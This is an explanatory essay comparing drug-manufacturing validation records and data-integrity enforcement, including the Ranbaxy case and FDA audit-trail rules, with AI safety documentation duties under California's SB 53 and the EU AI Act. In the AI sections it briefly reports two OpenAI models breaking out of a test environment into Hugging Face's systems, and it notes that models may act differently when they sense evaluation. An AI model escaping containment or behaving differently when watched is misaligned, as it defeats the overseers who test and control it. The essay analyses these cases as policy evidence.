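# Does requiring validation records make products safer? Evidence from drug manufacturing and AI safety testing

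## Validation records in drug manufacturing and AI laboratories

Validation is documented evidence, gathered by testing, that a process, method or system reliably does what it should. Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally binding rules for making drugs, requires drug makers to have this evidence for every product they sell. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces GMP, including at foreign plants that supply American pharmacies. Developers of the most capable AI models have only recently faced similar requirements. The European Union has required them since August 2025, and California since January 2026, to document how they handle severe risks and to disclose some of their test results. Both sets of rules are based on the expectation that a firm that must document its safety work will do that work better and make safer products as a result.

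### One tablet and its record

A laboratory has to grind up or dissolve a tablet to measure the drug in it, so it can test only a sample, and patients take the untested tablets. *Process Validation* (2011), the FDA's guidance for manufacturers, treats tests on the finished product as insufficient on their own. The maker also has to show that the process consistently makes good product. The FDA's 1987 guideline called this "documented evidence", and regulators in Europe and elsewhere adopted the definition, according to ISPE (2016), an association of pharmaceutical engineers. The 2011 guidance extends validation over the product's whole life. Engineers first design the process and learn which settings matter, then show that the design works at commercial scale. The plant keeps collecting data for as long as it makes the product, to catch any drift.

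*Advanced QbD-Based Process Optimization of Clopidogrel Tablets* (Bak, Woo and colleagues, 2025) describes the development of a process for making 75 mg tablets of clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots. The powders are blended, pressed into granules between rollers, blended again, mixed with a lubricant and compressed. Most of these steps have a setting that can spoil the tablet. Poor blending leaves some tablets with too much drug and others with too little, and too much lubrication can make the tablet dissolve more slowly. For the first blending step, the team ran the blender for 9, 11 and 13 minutes and each time took samples from ten places in the powder. Average drug content was between 98.7% and 99.4% of the target, and every sample was between 97.7% and 101.2%. The limits were 95% and 105%, so the team set a target of 11 minutes and a permitted range of 9 to 13 minutes.

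After this design work, the manufacturer writes a protocol for qualifying the process for sale, before making any trial batches. The protocol sets the operating conditions, tests, sampling points, statistical methods and acceptance criteria (the results that count as a pass). It also specifies what staff must do when something goes wrong. The plant's quality unit, the department that can approve or reject, must sign the protocol before the run starts. Then the people who will normally do the job make commercial-scale batches under normal conditions, with heavier sampling than they will use later.

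For the clopidogrel tablet, the core of such a protocol would be a short list of criteria. Bak and colleagues checked these four in five compression runs at different machine speeds:

| Measure | Acceptance criterion | Results across the five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average tablet weight | 305 mg ± 3% | 303.3 to 307.5 mg |
| Drug content | 95.0 to 105.0% of the label | 98.5 to 100.0% |
| Uniformity between tablets (acceptance value) | 15.0 or less | 2.9 to 4.1 |
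| Drug released in 30 minutes | At least 80% | Above 80% in every run |

The uniformity criterion shows how exact a drug specification can be. *Application of Mathematical Models to Determine the Feasibility of Amorphous Drug Layering* gives the formula that the American, European and Japanese pharmacopoeias share:

AV = |M − X| + k × s

Here X is the average drug content of the tested tablets as a percentage of the label, s is the standard deviation between them, and k is 2.4 for a sample of ten. M is a reference value that equals X when X is between 98.5% and 101.5%, which makes the first term zero. Otherwise, M is the nearer of those two limits. In the first of the five runs, the average was 100.5% and the standard deviation was 1.7, so the result was 2.4 × 1.7, or 4.1, which anyone with the ten measurements can recalculate. If the average had been 95% with the same standard deviation,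 the result would have been 3.5 + 4.1, or 7.6, which would still pass.

A development study of this kind has no deviations and no sign-off. Suppose instead that in a qualification batch an operator runs the blender for 15 minutes, and one of the ten powder samples comes back at 87%. The record should include both facts. Under the FDA guidance, the firm needs a documented, scientific justification to leave the odd sample out of the analysis, and looking like a mistake is not enough. The final report must address the long blending, the stray result and any correction, and state clearly whether the process met the conditions in the protocol. The quality unit reviews and approves the report too. With rare exceptions, the firm may start selling only after that approval. A process can pass even if some tablets have visible defects. *Robustness Optimization of an Existing Tablet Coating Process*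 describes a plant that made three commercial-scale validation batches and still found white spots on some tablets, but the number was within the specification.

The FDA's guidance is a recommendation, but manufacturers are legally required to follow GMP. US law counts a drug as adulterated if its maker did not follow GMP, even if tests find nothing wrong with the drug itself.

### From inspection to import alert

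The FDA ranks plants by risk each year to decide where to send its investigators, and it can also visit a plant in response to specific information. Investigators who see conditions that may break the law list them on Form 483 and go through the list with the plant's senior managers at the end of the visit. According to the FDA's published answers about the form, the list is not a final decision that the firm broke the law. It is also incomplete, because investigators write down only what they saw and leave out anything whose significance was unclear at the time.

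The company then generally has 15 business days to reply, as the FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance* explains. Agency staff review the form, the investigators' longer report and evidence, and the company's reply, and aim to classify the inspection within 90 days. "No action indicated" means the plant is in an acceptable state. "Voluntary action indicated" means investigators found objectionable conditions but the agency trusts the plant to correct them. "Official action indicated" (OAI), the worst outcome, means the plant's compliance is unacceptable.

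After an OAI classification alone, the FDA may withhold approval of new drugs that list the plant, and government purchasers may buy elsewhere. The FDA generally lifts the classification only after investigators have returned and confirmed the repairs. Meanwhile, it can send a warning letter, which is a public letter that lists serious violations and demands correction. For foreign plants, it can also issue an import alert. The FDA's *Detention Without Physical Examination of Drugs* (2026), alert 66-40, covers firms that have not met the manufacturing rules and allows officials to hold their shipments at the border without examining them, based on the condition of the plant alone. The Department of Justice can also go to federal court to seek seizures, injunctions that shut a plant, and criminal convictions.

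Few inspections lead that far. According to the FDA, more than 90% find acceptable compliance, though that figure seems to include plants in the middle category, where investigators found something wrong. The figure also depends on what investigators can see in a visit of a few days, and much of what they see is the plant's records.

### The AI counterpart

The closest equivalent to drug testing in an AI laboratory is a safety evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to. Testers might ask a model for help with the hard steps of making a pathogen, set it to break into a purpose-built computer network, or watch whether it works around its own monitoring. The developer describes these tests and their results in a system card (also called a model card or model report), published with the model. The developer also publishes a broader document, a frontier AI framework,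 which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models, including what level of ability should trigger which safeguards.

So the framework serves some of the purposes of a protocol, and the system card serves as the validation report. The documents correspond only loosely, because a drug protocol covers one process and sets the number of samples and the pass mark before the run, while a framework covers all of a developer's frontier models and may describe its thresholds in general terms.

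Two laws now apply to these documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can meet those duties.

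| | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Write | A framework on ten topics, among them capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security of model weights and internal use | Technical documentation on training and testing; for systemic-risk models, documented adversarial tests and, under the Code, a safety framework |
| Publish | The framework; any material change, with reasons, within 30 days; with each new model, summaries of risk assessments, results and outsiders' involvement | A summary of the training content; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model report where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk |
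| Submit | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, every three months or on another schedule that the developer chooses; critical safety incidents within 15 days | Technical documentation on request; reports of serious incidents; under the Code, the framework and a safety report on each model |
| Keep | Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years | Under the Code, safety documentation for ten years after release |

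The bottom row matters most for anyone who wants to check a test afterwards. California's retention duty covers passages that a developer redacts from a published document, but not the evaluation's raw results, prompts or logs. A developer could therefore publish a summary, discard the underlying records and still comply with that provision. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, and it makes a developer's failure to follow its own framework a separate violation. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows only the state's Attorney General to sue.

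SB 53 requires developers to report only critical safety incidents, in which a stolen model or a loss of control causes death or injury, a catastrophic risk comes to pass, or a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California considered the episode below the reporting threshold. Brando Benifei, who led the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

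By December 2026 the two regimes had come to differ in how far officials can investigate beyond the documents. The EU's duties on model providers date from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

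SB 53 gives California no comparable power to inspect. New York and Illinois have passed similar transparency laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. In September 2026 California's governor ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification. Moses's survey of the state's laws, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), found in mid-November that SB 53 was still the only one that imposed binding duties on developers. The Attorney General and a state senator have since proposed a bill to slow AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026), but it is not law.

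### Why a duty to document might make products safer

An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as relying on "transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". That phrase skips several steps. A published document does not stop a model from helping to build a weapon, any more than a signed batch record stops a tablet from containing the wrong dose. For the duty to work, something has to happen between the paper and the product. Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

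1. The record is a true account of what happened.
2. The work that it records is capable of finding dangerous faults.
3. Someone independent of the firm checks the record.
4. A bad finding costs the firm more than doing the work properly would have.

If all four hold, firms change what they do, and their products become safer.

The last two premises work together. Suppose proper testing costs a firm c, a checker catches poor testing with probability p, and a firm that is caught loses L. A firm that looks only at money will test properly when p × L is greater than c. If checkers catch one case in ten, the loss has to be more than ten times the cost of proper testing. Frequent inspection with mild consequences can therefore give the same incentive as rare inspection with severe ones, but if either p or L is close to zero, the other hardly matters.

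Some defenders of these laws would find this argument too strict. People who have to write down why they chose a setting may think harder about it, even without an inspector. One reason the FDA guidance gives for documentation is that colleagues at later stages need to know the basis for earlier decisions. When laboratories publish their documents, journalists, customers and rivals can also check them and embarrass the laboratory if they find faults. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, treats the law largely as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that legislators can write better rules later. On that view, the law could succeed without changing any laboratory's conduct in the meantime.

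These benefits mean that weak checking or weak penalties would reduce the effect of a documentation duty without necessarily eliminating it. But they all depend on the first two premises. A false record misleads journalists and legislators as much as inspectors. So does an honest record of a test that could not have found the fault, and it may do extra harm if it reassures readers. California's legislature seems to have recognized that disclosure alone would not be enough, since one of its findings in SB 53 is that safety will also depend in part on developers taking due care.

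### Paperwork compliance

When the argument fails, the result is usually paperwork compliance, in which the required documents pass review but the safety work is missing or makes no difference. Paperwork compliance takes two forms.

One problem is that people don't follow the rule. The procedure requires a test and the file contains a result, but nobody ran the test, or someone repeated it until it passed and deleted the other results. Drug regulators have found many such cases. The AI equivalent would be a laboratory that commits in its framework to an evaluation before each release, then releases a model without one.

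Companies can also follow a validation rule fully and keep accurate records without making the product any safer. Drug validation itself went through years like this, when the accepted proof of a good process was three consecutive commercial-scale batches that met the standard. Yang points out in *Process Validation* that firms could honestly pass with little understanding of the process, that the characteristics they measured might not reflect the quality of the product, and that three good batches left the chances of the next one unknown. The 2011 guidance, which emphasized design and continued monitoring, was largely a response to that weakness. In *The Much-Feared FDA Form 483*, Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, also warns against quality systems that add inefficiency "with no real benefit".

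The two forms need different remedies. An inspector can expose a test that nobody ran by comparing the file with the instrument's own log. The same inspector would approve the three-batch study, because its record is complete and true. Finding fault with that study requires judging whether the test was any good, which takes knowledge of the product more than knowledge of the rules.

### Where the comparison with drugs is weak

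Most AI safety tests lack the agreed specifications that drug tests have. The acceptance value for tablet uniformity has the same formula and limit in three pharmacopoeias, so an inspector can compare a result with a limit that the manufacturer did not set. SB 53 requires developers to describe the thresholds they use but lets them choose those thresholds. Moses notes that no California law sets a standard that a model must meet before release. Two developers could therefore get the same score on the same evaluation, reach opposite conclusions about whether their models are dangerous, and both fully comply with the law.

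The tests also serve different purposes. Process validation shows that a plant makes the same tablet every time. Clinical trials determine, before the drug goes on sale, whether that tablet is safe to take. AI developers have no equivalent earlier trial, so they must use the safety evaluation itself to find out whether the product is dangerous. Each evaluation covers a new model, whose behavior depends on what millions of users will type into it.

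Testing an AI model can also change the result. The model may act differently when it has signs that it is being evaluated, whereas a tablet dissolves at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring. SB 53's definition of an incident already covers models that deceive their developers.

These differences affect some of the four premises more than others. Three of the premises concern how companies and regulators behave: firms keep honest records, inspectors catch those that do not, and penalties influence decisions. The drug industry's experience with these should apply reasonably well to AI laboratories. The fourth premise is that the tests can find the fault. Drugs are close to the best case for this, since their tests draw on decades of chemistry and a shared pass mark, yet the industry spent years using a three-batch rule that provided little evidence about later batches.

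## False and missing records in drug plants

The argument for documentation depends on the records being true. Drug regulators have had many chances to check whether they are, because the law lets them read a plant's files, copy its computer data and question the staff who made both.

### The ALCOA attributes

The FDA defines data integrity as the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data. In its guidance *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the agency expects data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original (or a true copy) and accurate, or ALCOA for short. It expects firms to maintain these qualities from the time the data are created until the firm may discard them. The same expectation applies to metadata, the information needed to understand the data. In the FDA's example, the number 23 means nothing without a unit such as milligrams. Laboratory metadata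 also includes the time of the reading, the instrument and the user's login.

Brennan (2015), in *FDA Form 483s From India*, went through 50 Form 483s that the FDA had issued to Indian plants over two years. Most of the entries concerned commonplace faults in documents or procedures. Some were much worse, and among them is a breach of every ALCOA attribute:

| Attribute | What it requires | What investigators reported |
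|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies the one person who did the work | At Sun Pharmaceutical's Dadra site, six generic accounts could delete particle sizes and change sample weights, and nobody could trace a change to an employee |
| Legible | People can read every entry for as long as the firm must keep it | At Mylan's Bangalore site, staff wrote filling-room data in erasable marker on laminated sheets, and some sheets showed signs of erasure and overwriting |
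| Contemporaneous | Staff record the work as they do it | At Apotex Research, a microbiologist wrote new dates on old culture plates to make it look as if an earlier test had taken place |
| Original | The firm keeps the first record or a true copy | At Ipca Laboratories, a quality officer had partly shredded training forms for several operators |
| Accurate | The record matches what happened | At Akorn India, someone altered a report on microbes in the air while photocopying it for the investigators |

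A Form 483 is not a final finding, and Ipca's staff called the shredding a mistake.

The acronym leaves out completeness, although many of the worst cases involve incomplete records. If an analyst tests a sample four times and deletes three failing results, the remaining entry can still be signed, readable, prompt, original and accurate. US regulations address this by requiring laboratories to keep "complete data derived from all tests".

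### Rules for electronic records

By the 1990s, drug plants were moving their records onto computers, where old contents can be overwritten without the mark that a correction on paper usually leaves. The FDA responded with *Part 11* (1997), a regulation on electronic records and signatures. It requires an audit trail, which is an automatic, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted a record. A change may not hide the earlier entry, and the firm must keep the log at least as long as the record. Only authorized people may use the system. Each electronic signature must belong to one person, and the signed record must show whether that person was its author, reviewer or approver.

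Companies had complained that broad readings of Part 11 raised costs and discouraged new technology without much benefit to public health. In *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), the FDA announced that it would read the regulation narrowly. While it reconsidered the text, it would not enforce Part 11's own requirements on validation, audit trails, retention and copying. It continued to enforce the controls on access and signatures and the older GMP rules about records. A plant still could not lawfully erase a failing result, but the FDA no longer used Part 11 to require the log that would reveal the erasure. In 2018 the agency still described its reconsideration as pending.

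In practice the FDA worked from the older rules. The consultant Unger notes in *FDA's New Data Integrity Guidance* that the agency had enforced data integrity since the early 2000s but was late to publish guidance. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2018), a growing number of warning letters from 2014 onward prompted a draft in April 2016. The final version came out in December 2018.

Most answers in the FDA guidance explain binding regulations. Anyone who reviews a batch record must also review its audit trail. The person with administrator rights over laboratory software should be independent of the people whose results it holds. A printout is not enough when the instrument's file can be reprocessed, partly because it may omit the part of the spectrum where a contaminant would appear. The FDA may also inspect e-mails that authorize the release of a batch. A firm must formally investigate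 any tip it receives about falsification.

The European counterpart is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), guidance on computerized systems that took effect on June 30, 2011. The Commission consulted on a stricter draft from July to October 2025, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) planned to finish the revision by the end of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*. In April 2026, an EMA official said the drafters had sorted about 2,900 comments and still had to review them in detail (Paris, 2026, *European GMP Regulations*). The companion annex on artificial intelligence was still a draft in early November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. Since the agency is revising the two annexes in parallel, the 2011 text of Annex 11 appears to remain in force.

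### How a failing sample gets a passing record

Laboratories often use chromatography to measure the amount of drug in a tablet. An analyst dissolves the sample and pumps the solution through a column, and the ingredients come out at different times. A detector records a peak for each ingredient, and the area under the drug's peak is used to calculate the amount. Suppose the tablet must contain 95 to 105% of its labeled dose, and the result is 93%.

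An honest laboratory now investigates, since an air bubble in the instrument or a weighing mistake could have caused the result. As with an outlying powder sample in a validation batch, the laboratory may set the result aside only for a documented scientific reason, and the quality unit must still see the 93% result.

A laboratory that skips the investigation can keep testing samples until one reads at least 95%, then report only that one. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance." Measurements scatter around the true value, so even a bad batch will pass if it is tested enough times. Investigators described retesting as company practice at Apotex Research whenever chromatography gave a failing or otherwise unwelcome result.

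An analyst can use an unreported trial run to find out whether a sample will pass before starting the official test. Laboratories have good reason to check an instrument before using it, and they normally do so with a standard solution of known strength. Some analysts abuse this check by injecting the actual sample under a label such as "test" or "equilibration" and starting the official run only if the sample passes. A reviewer then sees only passing results in the official folder. The FDA treats this as a disguised form of "testing into compliance", which means repeating tests until one passes. It accepts a production sample for the instrument check only if the laboratory has properly characterized it as a standard, has a written procedure, and takes it from a different batch than the one being tested.

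The analyst can also alter the calculation rather than the sample. Chromatography software lets the user move the baseline from which it measures a peak, which makes the peak appear larger or smaller. Sometimes the software has drawn the baseline badly and a person should correct it. But the FDA expects such corrections to be unusual in most analyses, and the laboratory must keep every version of the result along with the reason for the change.

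A working audit trail would record all of this, which gives a dishonest laboratory a reason to switch it off. According to Alston & Bird, the conduct described in warning letters since 2014 includes disabling audit trails at the time of the inspection. Anyone with administrator rights may be able to stop the log, delete unwanted runs and restart the log. That can leave a gap, which looks suspicious but does not show which runs were deleted.

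An audit trail is of little use when staff share logins, even if it runs continuously. If the log records that "Lab1" changed a sample weight at 4:10, any of a dozen people could have made the change. The FDA permits shared accounts only for viewing data, and staff cannot use them to sign off a review because no one could tell who the reviewer was.

Staff backdate forms when work was late or never done. Alston & Bird's summary of warning letters includes batch records signed by people who had not done the review, and entries for activities that nobody had performed. The FDA recommends bound notebooks with numbered pages, or numbered sets of blank forms that the firm counts after use, so that anyone who replaces a page has to account for the original.

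If staff destroy an original record, investigators can't check the official version against it. Sometimes this begins innocently, when staff jot readings on loose paper, copy them into the notebook and throw the paper away. The FDA forbids this whatever the motive, because nobody can tell afterwards whether the copy matches the original. At Sun's Ahmednagar site, investigators found scrap paper with what appeared to be data from several batches.

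### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy Laboratories was India's largest drug maker and sold generic versions of many common medicines in the United States. *Dirty medicine*, an investigation for Fortune (Eban, 2013), begins on August 18, 2004, when Dinesh Thakur, a Ranbaxy executive, met his boss near New Delhi. Thakur then had each of his staff take a region of the world and check the raw manufacturing data for the drugs sold there against what Ranbaxy had told regulators, according to an extract in ThePrint. Nobody at the company had made this comparison before. Separate groups had developed products for separate regions and almost never shared information, so no one knew completely how the company had won its approvals.

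According to Fortune, Thakur filed a confidential whistleblower complaint in the United States in 2007 describing how Ranbaxy fabricated and falsified data to win FDA approvals. The FDA placed the company under an import alert in 2008 (Gaffney, 2013, *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Felony Charges in Largest False Claims Case Ever*). In 2012 Ranbaxy accepted a consent decree, a court order that both sides agreed to.

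Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty on May 13, 2013. It admitted to seven felonies, three for adulterated drugs and four for knowingly making false statements to the FDA, according to the International Business Times. It agreed to pay $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims, the largest drug safety settlement with a generic manufacturer up to that time, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). The drugs came from plants in Paonta Sahib and Dewas, India.

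Many of Ranbaxy's admissions concerned stability tests. To find out how long a drug lasts on the shelf, a manufacturer stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals, often months apart. Ranbaxy acknowledged that its testing records were incomplete and its stability program inadequate. It had also failed to alert the FDA about drugs that broke down too quickly. It went on distributing an acne drug for 13 months after the drug had failed a stability test, and it waited several months before recalling a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, according to *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*, a law firm's summary of the Justice Department's announcement. According to the announcement, Ranbaxy also gave the FDA false test dates. It had run some stability tests weeks or months after the dates it reported, and had run others within days of each other instead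 of months apart, which is too close together to establish a drug's shelf life.

The court unsealed Thakur's complaint on the day of the plea. His share of the settlement was about $48.6 million, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. Prosecutors charged no current or former executives. According to the law firm Skadden (2013), the company replied that the conduct was several years old and that its current managers had cooperated fully. Because Ranbaxy settled the civil case, no trial tested the complaint's wider allegations about fabricated applications. Ten days after the plea, Eban (2013) reported in *The latest to claim fraud at generic Lipitor maker Ranbaxy* that the company's owners were alleging fraud too.

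Workers at a Ranbaxy plant in northern India were still forging records in early January 2014, less than eight months after the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $500 million over false statements and poor manufacturing. The FDA had planned an unannounced inspection for a Monday, but it suspected that word had leaked and sent its two investigators on Sunday instead. In an excerpt from her book *Bottle of Lies*, Eban writes that they found dozens of workers in the quality control laboratory backdating stacks of half-finished forms for training, cleaning and laboratory analysis. A notebook on one desk listed the documents the workers still had to forge. The FDA sent a warning letter and blocked the plant's drugs.

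### Aarti Drugs and Semler Research

At Aarti Drugs, one of the later cases in Brennan's review, analysts had set the laboratory software to overwrite earlier chromatography data, so each new result automatically deleted the one before. The production records showed one employee doing manual work on two different products at the same time, which is physically impossible. A quality assurance officer had answered four of seven questions correctly in a test on how to handle deviations, but the marker had recorded a satisfactory 8 out of 10. Two of Aarti's facilities were on the FDA's import alert list by 2015.

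Outside laboratories have also falsified data. A generic drug maker usually has to show bioequivalence rather than repeat the original clinical trials. Bioequivalence means that about as much of the drug reaches the blood, and about as fast, as with the original product. To test this, volunteers take both versions and a laboratory measures the drug in their blood samples. Many companies contract this work out, and some used Semler Research Center in Bangalore.

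FDA inspectors at Semler's Bangalore facility found that the company had manipulated samples from people in its studies. The agency then told companies that had relied on Semler, for pending applications or for drugs already on sale, to repeat the work. Pink Sheet's *CRO Inspection Fall-Out* called this a rare move. This kind of fraud is harder to find in the files than a deleted result, because if someone swaps or dilutes a blood sample before it reaches the instrument, the measurement, audit trail and signatures can all be genuine.

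Regulators had similar suspicions about another Indian contractor, GVK Biosciences. Brennan notes that in 2015 the EMA recommended suspending a number of medicines that depended on GVK's trials. Hiring an outside tester does not guarantee that the records are true, because a contractor that needs more work from the client has some of the same reasons to produce a good result as the client's own staff. The same would be true of a firm that an AI developer pays to evaluate its models.

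### How common false records are

Nobody has measured the share of drug plants that keep false records. Craven (2024), in *Data integrity is ‘biggest issue’ for drug, API firms during inspections*, reports that FDA compliance officer Yasamin Ameri called data integrity "the biggest issue" that investigators identify. A more recent review makes the problem look smaller. Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu (2025), in *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance*, found data integrity concerns in 15% of the 85 letters they reviewed, which the FDA posted between January 1 and December 9, 2025. The share was 60% for letters to Indian sites, 21% for Chinese sites and 10% for American sites.

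The country figures rest on very few letters. Fifteen percent of 85 is about 13 letters. American sites received 59% of the total, or about 50 letters, so their 10% accounts for five of the 13. That leaves eight for the rest of the world, and the published percentages are then consistent only if the Indian figure is three letters out of five. A difference of one letter would have changed that figure to 40% or 80%. Pazhayattil and colleagues suggest that the disparity may reflect differences in "quality culture". They may be right, but India had more than 550 plants registered with the FDA in 2015, and five letters to plants already in serious trouble are weak evidence about the rest.

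Secondary accounts give much higher shares for earlier years, about 80% of warning letters in fiscal 2016 and 57% in 2018, but the original counts are hard to trace. Even if they were easier to trace, I would be wary of concluding from the drop to 15% in 2025 that the industry has largely cleaned up its records.

The two samples differ. Pazhayattil and colleagues studied letters to makers of finished drugs and classed 11% as going to over-the-counter manufacturers. In Ameri's breakdown of the 60 manufacturing letters that the FDA had issued by May 2024, 88% concerned over-the-counter drugs. The drug market cannot have changed that much in a year, so the two counts must differ in which letters they cover or how they label them. A fifth of the 2024 letters also came from requests for records, which are unlikely to uncover deleted files because the firm sends documents and no investigator has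 to enter the laboratory.

Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a data integrity problem. Some may count only letters in which the FDA uses the phrase, while others may count any breach of a rule about records. In the 2025 set, the review counted 13 letters under data integrity, but 22 cited poor review of production records or poor investigation of discrepancies, so a broader definition would have produced a higher percentage. The most common violation, cited in 49 letters, concerned tests to confirm the identity of ingredients. A plant that never ran such a test or claimed to have run it would be missing a record but would not have falsified one.

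Even if counted consistently, the share of inspections that turn up false records depends on both how many plants falsify and how often investigators notice. If 40% of plants falsify and investigators catch a quarter of them, 10% of inspections produce a citation. If better training doubled the catch rate, citations would double even though no plant had changed. Something similar happened in India in 2014 and 2015, when the FDA tried inspections with little or no notice. The rate of OAI findings, the worst outcome, rose by almost 60%, according to Eban. The plants are unlikely to have suddenly become that much worse. A falling count is just as ambiguous, since it could come from honest records, more careful forgery or investigators with other priorities.

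The letters show that the problem has lasted for more than a decade and affects large multinational firms as well as small ones. It also extends beyond India, since by the 2025 review's percentages, American sites received more of the letters citing data integrity than Indian sites did.

### What exposed the false records

All these plants were required to keep records, and many had plenty to show. The rules did not prevent the frauds, but they helped expose several of them by forcing firms to keep records that contradicted their official accounts. Thakur's staff could check Ranbaxy's claims only because the raw manufacturing data still existed. At Aarti, two sets of production records showed the same worker doing two jobs at the same time. Akorn's air-sampling report was suspicious because investigators had asked for a copy of an existing document, and the document was changed when it was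 copied.

Each additional original record makes it harder to fake a passing test, because the result has to agree with the instrument's log, the login times, the weighing record, the stock of reference material and the attendance sheet. The Ranbaxy workers needed a written list to keep track of what they had to forge. If the law had required only a signed summary, one person could have written it in a few hours.

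Comparing records is not always enough to expose false ones. During the Indian trial of short-notice inspections, investigators visited a plant whose sterility paperwork was in perfect order, with results for air, water and surface samples that did not exist. Comparing documents might not have revealed this, and the investigators had to look for the samples themselves. At Ranbaxy, an insider with access to data from across the company made the decisive comparison, and the guilty plea came almost nine years after he started. The known cases are also a biased set, because a forger who makes every record agree is less likely to appear in a review.

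The pharmaceutical evidence supports requiring the original records behind a firm's records instead of taking the firm's records on trust. SB 53's retention rule does not require keeping the raw results of AI safety tests.

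## Documents without effective testing

Suppose that every record in a plant is true and complete. The records may still be poor evidence that the product is safe, because a bad product might have passed the same tests. Bayes' rule gives the value of a pass:

odds of safety after a pass = odds before × P(pass if safe) ÷ P(pass if dangerous)

If a safe product always passes a test and a dangerous one passes one time in 20, a pass multiplies the odds that the product is safe by 20. If a dangerous product passes 19 times in 20, a pass multiplies those odds by only about 1.05, and the firm learns almost nothing. The case for documentation therefore depends on tests in which a pass greatly raises the odds of safety, and there are reasons to expect that organizations will often keep running tests in which a pass barely changes them.

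### Why organizations keep procedures that do little

In the 1970s, most theories of organizations assumed that companies and public bodies had departments, written policies and formal programs because these helped to coordinate work. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) proposed that organizations also have them because courts, governments and the public regard certain structures as the mark of a responsible organization. Under this theory, an organization that adopts those structures gains support and is more likely to survive, whether or not they improve its work.

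The adopted procedures often fit the work badly because they apply general rules to particular cases, and close inspection would expose this. Organizations therefore tend to separate their official structure from their daily activity, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague, make inspection ceremonial and avoid collecting data on results. In their example, a hospital treats patients but tries to ignore its cure rates. This can continue without anyone lying, because staff and outsiders assume that everyone else is doing the job properly. Meyer and Rowan describe this confidence as "in no way fraudulent".

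They expected decoupling mainly where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. A customer or a court can examine a car and find it defective, but showing that a high school graduate is defective is much harder. They also mention that a large defense contractor may get paid for following agreed procedures even if the product does not work. A tablet falls in between, since a laboratory can measure the drug in one tablet but not in next year's batches. The risk that an AI model will cause a catastrophe is harder to judge than either a tablet or a graduate. The paper offers propositions with illustrations, though, and does not measure how common decoupling is.

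In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power wrote that auditors often cannot examine an organization's work itself, so they examine its system for controlling that work. Organizations then arrange their work to leave evidence that auditors can check, he argued, and a good audit result may reveal more about that evidence than about the work.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, described two kinds of decoupling that match the two forms of paperwork compliance: a gap between policy and practice, when a rule is ignored, and a gap between means and ends, when following a rule achieves nothing. They argued that researchers had concentrated on ignored rules while useless compliance was becoming more common, as outsiders demanded more accountability and transparency. They expected organizations with a gap between means and ends to become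 more complex internally, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals.

Measures meant to stop firms from ignoring rules can increase useless compliance. A regulator who wants firms to obey will write exact, uniform rules and punish departures from them. Inspectors can check such rules easily, but a firm then has little freedom to use a better test when the required one doesn't suit its product. Some regulators may not mind useless compliance. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* argues that policymakers often promote a practice while quietly expecting organizations to adopt it only for show, contrary to the usual assumption that policymakers mean what they say.

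### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, applied similar ideas to workplace accidents. They use "safety work" to mean activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as risk assessments and safety meetings, and the "safety of work" to mean the prevention of injury. Because prevention is very hard to measure, companies offer evidence of safety work instead.

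In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) traced how a document might prevent an injury. A method statement describes how to do a job safely. It can prevent an injury only if someone reads it, behaves differently as a result and so changes conditions on the site. Provan had come across one that ran to 26 pages, for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware store.

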